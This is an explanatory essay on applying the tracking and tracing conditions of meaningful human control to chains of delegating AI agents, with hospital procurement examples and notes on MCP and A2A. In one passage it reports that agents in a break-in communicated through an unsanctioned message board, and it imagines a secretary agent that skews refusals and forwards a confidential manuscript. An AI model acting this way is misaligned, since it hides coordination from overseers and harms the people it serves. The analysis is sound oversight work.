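# Tracking and tracing responsibility through chains of delegating AI agents

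## What the tracking and tracing conditions require

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that act without step-by-step instructions. It requires people to keep enough control of such a machine to remain responsible for what it does. Most writing on the subject considers one machine at a time, such as a weapon or a car. With agents built on large language models, however, a person instructs one agent, that agent instructs others, and the last of them may do harm that the person neither asked for nor could have foreseen. This raises the question of whether anyone is still in responsible control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers an influential test with two conditions. The system must respond to the right human reasons (tracking), and some person must be able to understand it and answer for it (tracing).

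An agent is a language-model system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling software or sending messages. The software it calls, such as a database or a payment system, is a tool and has no goals of its own. A subagent is an agent started by another agent, usually inside the same organisation, and an orchestrator is an agent that splits up a job and hands out the parts. According to the developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation, receives a written brief from its parent agent, and returns only its final message. A subagent can start its own subagents, so one request can grow into a tree unless the developer caps its depth. Such trees can be large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal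 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The distinction between agent and tool is less clear in practice. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can call another as it would call a tool, with a defined input and output, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers. An agent called like a tool is still an agent, because it has to interpret its brief, and much of what the brief was meant to convey can be lost in that interpretation.

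An imaginary hospital order passes through five systems. A pharmacist tells the hospital's purchasing agent to restock heparin, a blood thinner, for the newborn unit, which uses a very weak strength. The purchasing agent starts a subagent to find a supplier, and the subagent sends a request to a wholesaler's sales agent. The sales agent passes the request to an agent at the company that runs the warehouse, and the warehouse agent calls a dispatch program, which releases the boxes. The pharmacist is the principal, the person on whose behalf the work happens. Each handover is a hop, and the hops form a delegation chain. Suppose the subagent's request gives the drug, the strength and the quantity but leaves out the newborn unit. The weak vials are out of stock, the warehouse agent substitutes stronger ones, and a baby receives an overdose.

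### From the weapons debate to a theory of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, credit Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that from 2013 pressed for international law to require such control over individual attacks. By 2014 the phrase was central to the United Nations talks on these weapons, according to Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*. Abbink and colleagues explain that it appealed to governments partly because they could discuss how much control people should keep without first defining "autonomy" and without banning every autonomous function.

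A person can be present and cause an outcome without having meaningful control over it. Few people would say that a soldier who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer gives the signal, with no grasp of the situation, controls the attack in any sense that matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that even a substantial causal contribution may fall short if the person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or does not understand what the system can do.

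None of this specified what control would require, so policy-makers and engineers could not put the principle into practice. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces the spread of meaningful human control from defence into automated driving and healthcare, but Liu and Xu still find no universally accepted definition. The 2018 account matters because it derives its requirements from an existing theory of responsibility, so readers can check the reasoning.

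That theory, set out in a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, is about when a person is morally responsible for an action. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, provided the actions come about in the right way. This is a convenient place to start because if responsibility depended on a special, uncaused human power behind each decision, handing a decision to a machine might remove responsibility at once.

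Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control", and it has two parts. The first is that the process leading to the action must be able to register strong reasons for acting otherwise and change the behaviour in response, across a fair range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and accept that going out would be right, but stay indoors because the phobia prevents them from acting on that reason.

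The other part is ownership, which means that the process by which people decide must be their own. They own it when they see that their choices have effects and that others may judge them morally for those effects, and when they have proper evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns the outcome because they knew the method was random. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well but decides by a process that belongs to someone else.

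Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of processes inside a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count the machine as part of the process through which people act, drawing on philosophers who hold that human thinking extends into artefacts and surroundings. With the machine included, responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition and ownership becomes the tracing condition. This extension is easy to accept for a weapon that one commander launches, but harder to accept when the process includes a warehouse agent belonging to a company that the pharmacist has never dealt with. Much of the difficulty with delegation chains comes from extending the process that far.

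### Tracking

The two philosophers turn to Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge for a precise version of responsiveness. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and justified belief can fall short of knowledge. For example, a viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the channel was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play resumes and Federer wins this year's final too. The viewer is right, with decent grounds, but would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

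Nozick therefore requires that the belief would have been different if the facts had been different. Applied to a machine that someone uses to find out whether P is the case, the requirement becomes a pair of conditionals:

- If P were not the case, the machine would not report that P.
- If P were the case, the machine would report that P.

These are claims about what would happen, so a record of past behavior cannot settle them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures without error. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, and the program had learned to detect snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking wolves despite its perfect record. A long run of correct hospital orders has the same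 weakness as evidence, since the chain may have delivered the right heparin for a year only because the weak vials were always in stock.

Meaningful human control requires a system's behaviour to follow both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. In the military example, the system must register whether children are present at the target, and it must act differently if the commanders' reasons for or against the attack change. A chain can do well on one requirement and badly on the other. The warehouse agent read the stock level correctly, but its behaviour did not depend on the pharmacist's reason. It would have sent the same boxes if the heparin had been for an adult ward, where the stronger vials would do no harm.

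Such failures can easily occur when agents delegate work. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which describes a research system with one main agent and a layer of subagents, reports that subagents start with no knowledge of earlier progress. When the brief contained only an instruction, they tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts the main agent had already confirmed. This only wasted work, but the same problem applies when the consequences are more serious, because a reason missing from the brief can't affect what happens further down the chain unless the receiving agent gets it from somewhere else.

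Tracking can be imperfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work by probabilities, as language models do, but say that people must set a reasonable threshold for how reliable the response has to be for a given purpose. For instance, they expect a service robot to respond more reliably to a user's distress in healthcare than in a shop. They also note that tracking can depend on what the people around a system know. A cockpit gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel level for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who haven't been told. Tracking can easily fail in this way after a handover between organisations.

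Designers can therefore improve tracking by changing a machine's surroundings without changing the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out. Similarly, the wholesaler could block all substitutions on orders from the hospital. The warehouse agent would be no better at recognising the needs of newborns, but it would no longer encounter the case in which it gets them wrong.

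### Tracing

The second condition, tracing, concerns responsibility that originates before the harm occurs. For example, a drunk driver who causes a crash is in no state to control the car, and would have an excuse if only the moment of the crash counted. Most people trace the responsibility to the driver's earlier decision to drink while knowing they would have to drive home. Tracing can also lead to someone else, such as a person who tampered with the brakes or drugged the driver's tea.

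In the standard cases, one person's earlier choice explains the same person's later failure. Autonomous systems involve several people, along with machines that contribute to the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an airliner's collision-avoidance system, which steers the plane away from danger in a split second. Pilots defer to it by default but can override it when, for example, the other plane's pilot has plainly overridden theirs. Before taking the controls, a pilot ought to check, or have someone else check, whether the system will allow the right action in an emergency. A pilot who skips this check and later finds that the system leaves no way to avoid a collision may be responsible because of that omission.

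The pilot cannot check everything, however, and relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot did what was reasonable and one of them did not, responsibility traces to that person. This dependence also gives designers a duty not to make the user's check impossible or unduly hard. The pharmacist is in roughly the same position as the pilot, except that part of the equipment belongs to other companies, which may not have promised the hospital any access to it.

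The condition itself requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and the role they hold.

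The tracing condition requires the same person to know the system's limits and expect to answer for it at the same time. It is not met if only an engineer knows the limits and only a manager expects to answer for the system.

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that person does not have to be close to the action, because people can exercise control in the morally relevant sense through technology and from a distance. They disagree with some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, who argue that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They also disagree with the opposite view, which they find in the work of M. Roorda, that commanders keep sufficient control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. A procedure can require a commander to assess a weapon's reliability, its resistance to tampering and its compliance with the law,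 but it cannot guarantee that the commander is able to do so. For agents, this means that the theory does not require human approval at every hop, but it does require someone who understands the chain, and a signed policy cannot replace that person.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the part of the condition about being held to account may also fail, however strict the legal duty, if people have too little training and experience with a system to regard its actions as their own. Abbink and colleagues similarly argue that the law cannot declare somebody to be in control just because it would be useful to have somebody to hold accountable. For example, a hospital rule that makes the pharmacist "responsible for all automated orders" does not establish whether the pharmacist controls any of them.

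Tracing therefore requires that people with the ability and motivation to prevent a bad outcome are in place before one occurs, not only that a culprit can be found afterwards. Abbink and colleagues distinguish forward-looking responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, from backward-looking responsibility, which means answering for it. Meaningful human control is supposed to secure both. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the two conditions to AI agents and emphasizes prevention. Others write mainly of responsibility gaps, harms for which someone ought to be responsible but no one fittingly is. Baum and colleagues prefer to speak of closing a "control gap" by building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable. On either description, the hospital can fail the tracing condition even on a day when every order arrives correctly.

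### What the theory says about chains

A chain that meets both conditions may still behave badly, because the conditions help to establish whether people are in charge of it, not whether they are using it well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary for meaningful human control, and such control as necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be morally good. Their example is a commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon's behaviour reflects the commander's aims and reasons, and the commander is clearly to blame. A hospital that used its agents to hoard a scarce drug would be in the same position.

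A chain's length does not by itself violate the tracking condition. The 2018 paper requires tracking to hold "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" lie between a person and the final effect, but this does not guarantee that long chains can meet the requirement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that the growing distance between the original intent and the final execution may produce an "accountability vacuum", and that it may be unreasonable to expect a user to audit agents many hops away. This is consistent with the theory, because the person who satisfies the tracing condition need not be the user and could be an engineer at the hospital or someone at the wholesaler. But someone has to satisfy it, and each further hop gives that person more to understand.

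The theory also leaves open whose reasons count, as long as they are human. A system can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, provided it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of other people along the chain, who may include its designers or even legislators. For Baum and colleagues, the substance of control depends on "which reasons of which agents" a system should track. In the heparin order, the warehouse agent ignored the pharmacist's reason for wanting weak vials, but it may have followed the wholesaler's reason for allowing substitutions, which is to avoid leaving customers without stock. Whether tracking failed depends on which of these reasons the agent should have tracked, and on how much weight a broad commitment such as patient safety has against the immediate instruction to fill an order.

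### Tracing and provenance records

The word "tracing" suggests a log, and the abstract of the 2018 paper, which speaks of tracing an outcome back to at least one human, can be read that way. Engineers do want a provenance record that shows who passed what task, and what permission, to whom. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for one that nobody can alter afterwards, so that an auditor can follow the custody of a task along the whole chain.

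Existing logs often fall short of this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent A that delegates a task to an agent B, which calls an outside service through a third party's add-on and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A started the task, so an investigator can see which agent acted last but not where the task came from. Better logging can fix this, but the log would still only document handovers, while the tracing condition concerns what some person was in a position to understand.

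Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, come closer to bridging the difference. They argue that responsibility needs two kinds of evidence. One is a party's causal contribution to a harm, which they define as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had that party's relevant decisions been removed or neutralised)

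The other factor is what the party knew or should have known beforehand. Under this scheme, a party bears an individual share of responsibility only if its contribution is above zero and it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility falls to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring, but did not.

So even these strong advocates of provenance do not think a causal record is enough. Their richer version still differs from tracing because it measures foresight by what a reasonably informed actor in the same role should have anticipated, so a company can bear a share of responsibility even if nobody in it understood the chain. That may well be the right way to divide responsibility after a harm, but it does not ensure that anyone understands the chain beforehand. A complete log of the heparin order would show every handover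 from the pharmacist to the dispatch program, but it would not show whether anyone at the three organisations had realised that a substitution could reach the newborn unit.

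## Mapping who hands work to whom

Anyone who sets up a chain of agents, or investigates one after harm occurs, should first draw a diagram of the systems in it. For each handoff, the diagram should record who runs the receiving system, what instructions and permissions it receives, what it returns, which contract applies and who can stop the work.

The heparin order followed a single chain, but many jobs branch. Suppose a purchasing officer at the same hospital asks an orchestrator to reorder infusion tubing for at most 20,000 euros. The tubing must be latex-free, because some patients are allergic, and it must come from an approved supplier. The orchestrator starts a subagent to compare offers, and the subagent calls an outside data company's price tool. The orchestrator then orders through the supplier's sales agent, which books a delivery through a carrier's agent. IBM's *What is A2A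 protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a similar arrangement for a shop, where one agent monitors the stock database and another places orders with suppliers' agents.

The price tool can filter tubing by pump but not by latex content. The subagent searches by pump and reports the cheapest "compatible" tubing. The orchestrator assumes "compatible" means that the tubing meets all of the officer's requirements and orders it, so tubing that contains latex arrives on the ward.

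| Hop | Who runs the receiver | What goes down | What comes back | Contract | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer to orchestrator | Hospital | The full request; permission to spend up to 20,000 euros | Order confirmation | Hospital purchasing rules; contract with the AI provider | Officer, IT staff |
| Orchestrator to subagent | Hospital | "Compare offers for latex-free tubing"; permission to search | One "compatible" product and its price | None (internal) | Orchestrator, IT staff |
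| Subagent to price tool | Data company | Item, pump model, quantity | List of offers | Terms of use | Hospital, by not calling; data company, by refusing |
| Orchestrator to sales agent | Supplier | Product number, quantity, address; permission to charge the hospital's account | Order status and confirmation | Purchase contract | Supplier; the hospital can only ask |
| Sales agent to carrier's agent | Carrier | Collection and delivery details | Booking number, sent to the supplier | Between supplier and carrier | Supplier, carrier |

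The decisive change is in the subagent's reply. A map that recorded only instructions would miss it, showing a correct brief to the subagent and then a valid order for a real product, so an investigator might look for the fault at the supplier.

A company name may not be enough to say who runs a system. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent configured with instructions, tools and credentials, and the particular running copy. The hospital may rent the model from one firm, write the configuration itself and run many copies at once. If the subagent's behaviour changes, the cause could be the model or the configuration, and different people are in charge of each.

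### Subagents, tools and other firms' agents

The hospital has the most access to its own subagent. Its staff can store and read the subagent's brief, its calls and its reply. They can also rewrite its instructions, take away a tool or end the process. But if the orchestrator receives only the subagent's final message, it gets the word "compatible" but no information about the pump filter behind it.

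When the hospital calls an outside tool, it sees only what it sends and what it gets back. It chooses which values to send from those the data company has set the tool to accept. The hospital can decline to make a call, but whether it can undo one depends on the tool. A price lookup leaves nothing to undo, while a payment may be final. The map should also note whether ordinary software or another agent answers the call.

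The supplier's sales agent interprets the order and may start further agents that the hospital never hears of. The hospital can reword its request or choose another supplier, but it can't change how the agent works, and it has to ask for a task to be stopped. Its contract may give it further rights, such as the right to know which subcontractors handle an order.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* also separates outside agents that have earned trust from those the delegating agent has never worked with. It relates the choice between a subagent and an outside agent to an economic theory that firms exist because negotiating with outsiders and monitoring them can cost more than keeping work inside. On this account, a subagent is the option "where capabilities are fully known". That seems to overstate how well a language model's capabilities can be known. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same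 model can give different outputs for the same input, so owning an agent makes it easier to inspect but doesn't make it predictable.

### How the Model Context Protocol carries a tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. Its current version dates from 28 July 2026. At that time, developers were downloading its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers plan to release the next version in March 2027.

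The exchange has a few steps. The hospital's software asks the data company's server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, usually with a description, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The language model picks a tool and fills in the values, and the hospital's software sends the call. Without its identifiers and metadata, the subagent's call might look like this:

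```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "compare_prices",
    "arguments": {
      "item": "infusion tubing",
      "fits_pump": "P40",
      "quantity": 4000
    }
  }
}
```

The server replies with text or structured data, or with an error message that the model can use to correct its request.

The July version also removed sessions, the first change listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request must now contain everything the server needs to process it, and the server is not allowed to infer context from earlier requests. If the subagent mentioned latex in one call, the server should not apply that to the next. Each request's metadata adds little about the caller. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), every request must include the protocol version and the technical features the caller supports. The name of the calling software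 is optional, and the protocol doesn't verify it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the user the inputs before sending them. It leaves the form of any approval step to developers. A busy officer might still have approved the tubing order at such a step, because nothing in the item, the pump or the quantity was false. The officer would have had to notice that something was missing.

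### How Agent2Agent carries a task

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handovers such as the one from the orchestrator to the sales agent. Google published it in April 2025, and its maintainers froze version 1.0, the current one, in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another.

The supplier first publishes an agent card, a short file at a fixed web address. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* says the card must give the agent's name, version, description and skills, and the address where other agents can reach it. The card may also name the organisation behind the agent and include a digital signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, but not that the agent is good at the skills listed.

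The orchestrator then sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The sales agent may answer directly or create a task object. Google Cloud's *Task* lists the object's contents as an identifier, a status, the message history, any results, optional metadata and a second identifier that groups related tasks. The status goes from "submitted" to "working" and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The task can also pause while the sales agent waits for information or authorisation.

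The hospital sees little else, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without showing each other their plans, memory or tools. This makes commercial sense, since few suppliers would open their systems to every customer, but it means that the carrier does not appear in the hospital's task unless the sales agent mentions it. The hospital's own map therefore stops at the supplier. A person who is to meet the tracing condition for the whole chain will also need the supplier's part of the map, and will probably have to get it through the contract.

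The protocol's cancel command also may not stop a task. By default, Ghumare notes, a call to another agent does not return until the task has ended or paused. An orchestrator that keeps this setting may not receive the task's identifier, which it needs in order to cancel, until it is too late to cancel. Developers can avoid this by asking for an immediate reply or a stream of updates. Even then, according to the specification, "success is not guaranteed", because the work may already be finished or may have reached a stage the supplier can't interrupt. The cancel request also covers only the hospital's task with the supplier, and the supplier decides whether to cancel the delivery.

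### What the messages leave out about purpose

Neither protocol has a dedicated field for the purpose of a request or for the person it ultimately serves. In MCP, the tool's owner decides what a caller can express. The subagent had the requirement that the tubing be latex-free but had nowhere to put it. It should have reported to the orchestrator that it could not check for latex, but nothing in the protocol prompted it to.

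An A2A message can contain free text, so the orchestrator could have written "latex-free is essential, do not substitute". But the protocol does not require the sender to give a reason, or the receiver to pass one on. It also labels every message from the requesting side "user", whether a person or an agent several hops away wrote it. The sales agent can't tell from that label whether anyone at the hospital has read the order.

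Permissions have a related weakness. The Model Context Protocol's November roadmap (2026) acknowledges that the protocol's authorisation rules assume a person at a browser, although callers are increasingly agents that start subagents.

Both protocols let the receiver ask a question before going ahead. An MCP server can reply that it needs more input, and an A2A agent can pause the task. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, quoted in the MCP release announcement, expects to use this to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. But an agent asks only if it recognises a reason to. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses "zone of indifference", a term from research on organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. It warns that in a long chain each agent may become an "unthinking router", and recommends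 that agents challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to verify it.

In the tubing order, that advice would have helped the orchestrator more than the sales agent. The sales agent received a product number and a valid account, with nothing to suggest a mistake. The orchestrator had "latex-free" in its instructions and "compatible" in the reply, and could have asked whether the two terms meant the same thing.

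But sending more background is not always better. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that tasks needing a lot of context expose more private information, while tasks needing little are easier to give to less trusted parties. The hospital has good reason not to tell a data company about its patients' allergies, but it can still send the words "latex-free", which reveal nothing about any patient.

### Deciding how closely to examine each hop

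A large chain may have more hops than anyone can study in detail. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists eleven features of a task that bear on how to delegate it, among them cost, duration and complexity. Three are particularly useful for deciding where to look:

- Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be.
- Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the task's effects. Deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider is much harder to take back than drafting the email.
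- Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result. Software can check a formal proof, but open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight.

A hop deserves the closest examination when failure would do serious harm and nobody could undo it or easily detect it in time. Booking the carrier needs little attention, since a mistake would probably mean a late delivery, which the hospital would notice. The order to the sales agent needs more, because it commits money and is harder to reverse once the goods have left.

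The order depended entirely on the result of the price comparison, so the criticality of a hop has to include the criticality of whatever relies on its output. A quick review might underrate the comparison because it only reads data and seems to have no effects to undo.

The subagent's choice of words also made the result harder to verify. Anyone can check "latex-free" against the manufacturer's data sheet in a minute, but checking "compatible" requires knowing what the tubing is supposed to be compatible with. The best time to check is just before the order goes out, when the mistake is still easy to correct, and the check should use the officer's original words rather than the subagent's summary.

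A hop with a broad goal is likely to have more hops beneath it, because the agent that receives the instruction may have to divide the work further.

### How maps go wrong

A map drawn in advance can't include agents that don't exist yet. The orchestrator might start one subagent on a quiet day and twelve when prices are changing quickly. The hospital can still write down the rules beforehand, such as which agents may start others, how many and with what permissions, and then add the actual agents during the run. Matching actions to agents afterwards is difficult if the agents share credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations used shared access keys for their agents.

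An MCP server's list of tools may also change over time, and what it offers can depend on the caller's permissions. The hospital's software may be working from a stored copy of an old list. If the connection breaks before a reply arrives, the software has to resend the request under a new identifier, so one intended action may appear on the map as two. This hardly matters for a price lookup, but it could mean two deliveries if the tool places orders.

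Branches in a delegation chain can rejoin, so a tree diagram can't always represent the chain fully. If the orchestrator starts one subagent to compare prices and another to check materials, then combines their reports, the combined report has two parents. A diagram that allows each item only one parent will leave out the other. A2A messages can list the earlier tasks they draw on, but this is also optional. Rejoining branches can also make evidence look stronger than it is. For example, if both subagents consulted the same price tool, their agreement on a price isn't independent confirmation.

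Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. If the subagent saves "this tubing is compatible" in a shared memory, another agent may find the note months later and reorder the same product without receiving the officer's request. MCP tools can also let agents share data. For example, a server can keep a shopping basket under an identifier that the model passes back with each call, and two agents that both have the identifier and permission to use it can change the same basket. The map should show every store that more than one agent can write to, and who reads from it.

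Agents can communicate through channels that nobody designed. If they have access to a common folder, a ticket system or a public website, they can leave text there for others to read. According to the evaluator METR, supposedly isolated agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To find such channels, the hospital has to check what each agent can read and write, as well as the handovers that the designers intended.

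## Deciding whose reasons the chain must follow

A map of a chain shows who instructs whom, but not whose reasons should govern the result. In the heparin order, the pharmacist wants weak vials for newborns, the hospital's finance office wants low prices, the wholesaler wants to fill orders from the stock it has, and legislators want medicines to be safe. Nobody can test the tracking condition without first deciding which of these reasons the chain should respond to. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls this choice a primary challenge in meeting the condition. The choice is also a moral one, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge, so two people who accept their theory and agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether the system tracked the right reasons.

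### Proximal and distal reasons

Most actions have several reasons behind them. A driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to get home early to sleep well before work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, arrange such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons are close to a single action, like the driver's intention to steer right. Distal reasons are further from the action and include plans, values and the norms of a society. They are usually more complex and influence actions through more proximal reasons. A reason's place on the scale depends on its order in this sequence, not on how long the action takes to follow, so "steer away from that crater" is still a proximal reason even if a vehicle on Mars responds to it some 14 minutes late.

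A system can respond to proximal reasons but miss distal ones. In 2016 a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a lorry that was crossing the road, and the driver died. The car responded to proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had pressed the brake. But it could not respond by itself to the driver's distal intention to arrive safely. It didn't detect the lorry, and it couldn't recognise that the driver was not going to take over, which would have been a reason to slow down and stop. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control, if it makes the system respond to reasons it would otherwise miss.

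A language-model agent can depart from its user's priorities through many small actions that each seem reasonable. Baum and colleagues imagine a secretary agent that handles a research leader's messages and meetings, dozens of items an hour. Whenever it declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent puts older commitments to journalists and collaborators first. After a week, students seeking supervision have received a disproportionate share of the refusals. The leader regards mentoring as an important duty and would reject this pattern, though no single refusal would have revealed it. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, always to someone with a plausible claim to see it, until the confidential work is circulating widely.

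Asking the leader to approve each action might not help, because each action looks fine on its own. Similarly, if the hospital's purchasing agent always chose the cheapest approved heparin, it might change manufacturer every month and leave the newborn unit with six kinds of label on one shelf. Each purchase would be sensible, but the mix of labels would make a nurse in a hurry more likely to pick up the wrong vial.

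Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that when reasons conflict, the system should follow the most proximal reason that does not clash with a more distal one. In one of their examples, a driver, John, comes upon a crash late at night and wants to drive on. The car disables the accelerator, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to get home. They offer this rule as one possible policy and note that another could give drivers more freedom.

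The rule would have kept the strong vials out of the newborn unit if the warehouse agent had known about the newborns. But it equates distance with importance. A target for cutting the hospital's drug bill is more distal than the instruction to buy weak vials, so on a strict reading the target would override the instruction. Patient safety is also distal, but distance alone does not rank it above the budget, so somebody at the hospital has to.

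A ranking can still leave choices open. Kozlovski discusses cases in which reasons rule out the bad options without making any of the others best, such as a choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. If weak heparin is out of stock, the pharmacy might borrow some from another hospital or pay far more elsewhere, and both could be defensible. Kozlovski finds that existing proposals for tracking, including the scale of reasons, do not deal with such cases. The hospital can require its agents to bring such choices to a person.

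### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions and plans are not, strictly speaking, reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, typically a belief together with a desire. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. This distinction applies to both proximal and distal reasons, since people can be wrong about their next step or about their whole plan.

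Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons. The condition gets much of its appeal from theories of personal responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's, which are meant to explain, among other things, why an addict may lack control. Such an addict responds to motivating reasons, namely a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If control means responding to good reasons, a machine that merely follows what people happen to want does not provide control.

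If the pharmacist misremembers which strength the newborn unit uses and orders the strong vials, a chain that tracked only motivating reasons would deliver them, as the pharmacist intended. To track normative reasons, the chain would have to respond to the fact that these patients need the weak strength.

Kozlovski replies that tracking only good reasons can be wrong too. A gambling addict who plans to gamble away a child's college fund tells a self-driving car to go to a casino. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. This objection seems weaker in a hospital, because the pharmacist acts for patients and has no comparable freedom to make bad choices with their medicine. It is still a good argument against letting an agent quietly replace the pharmacist's order with one it considers better. If an order seems to conflict with the facts, the agent should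 ask about it.

Normative reasons create a further difficulty because they may belong to nobody in particular. If a daughter should visit her mother because it is her mother, the reason is hers, but if she should go because the visit would produce happiness, anyone able to produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason. Philosophers call reasons of the second kind agent-neutral, and on classical utilitarianism all moral reasons are like this. But supporters of the theory also use tracking to work out who is in control, by looking at whose reasons a system follows. The fact that strong heparin could harm a newborn is as much a reason for the wholesaler's staff as for the pharmacist, so a chain's response to that fact does not by itself show which of them is in control.

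Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but would then have to reject many widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but would lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. The third option, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to let the tracking condition cover only whether a system follows the right reasons and facts, and to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible.

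### Roles, and agents that have none

Baum and colleagues answer that roles tie reasons to persons. As a member of an institution, the research leader must protect confidential work, and as a supervisor, the leader must make time for students. Everyone may have some reason to care about these things, but the secretary agent's instructions include them because of the positions the leader holds. Likewise, the pharmacist, unlike a visitor to the hospital, has a duty to check the strength of a drug. Baum and colleagues accept that this answer limits the theory to cases where the system follows the reasons of someone with a suitable role.

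The subagent looking for a supplier gets its instructions from the purchasing agent, which has no role of this kind. Developers may write "you are a procurement manager" in an agent's instructions, but this only describes how they want it to behave. On the account that Baum and colleagues adopt, a role's duties come from holding a position in a social structure, and the purchasing agent holds no position that could make it answerable to anyone.

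The obvious way to extend their answer is to look past the purchasing agent to the pharmacist. The tracking condition does not require the relevant reasons to be those of the immediate instructor. The subagent can track the pharmacist's reasons as long as its search would change if those reasons changed. This works well for requirements that the purchasing agent passes on unchanged.

Instructions that the purchasing agent makes up are a less clear case. Suppose it tells the subagent to consider only suppliers that confirm within a minute. The pharmacist never asked for this, but it may be a reasonable way to get the order done. If so, the instruction's authority comes from the pharmacist's purpose, and it should lapse when it stops serving that purpose. If the instruction excludes the only wholesaler with weak vials in stock, no one's role supports it, and the subagent is following a reason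 that belongs to no human. Whoever reviews the chain should therefore be able to name, for every instruction, a person whose role gives a reason for it. If there is no such person, the hospital should remove the instruction or have someone adopt it.

Roles also do not settle conflicts when one agent serves several people. The finance officer and the senior doctor on the newborn unit have duties too, and the same purchasing agent serves them both. Their roles narrow the choice to a few people but do not determine which of them the agent should follow. Baum and colleagues explicitly exclude deployments with several principals, agents that negotiate with one another, and principals that are institutions, and the heparin order has all three features. Veluwenkamp's solution looks safer for chains like this one. The hospital can use roles to find the reasons that should count, but it should not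 infer from tracking alone who is responsible.

### Writing the reasons down

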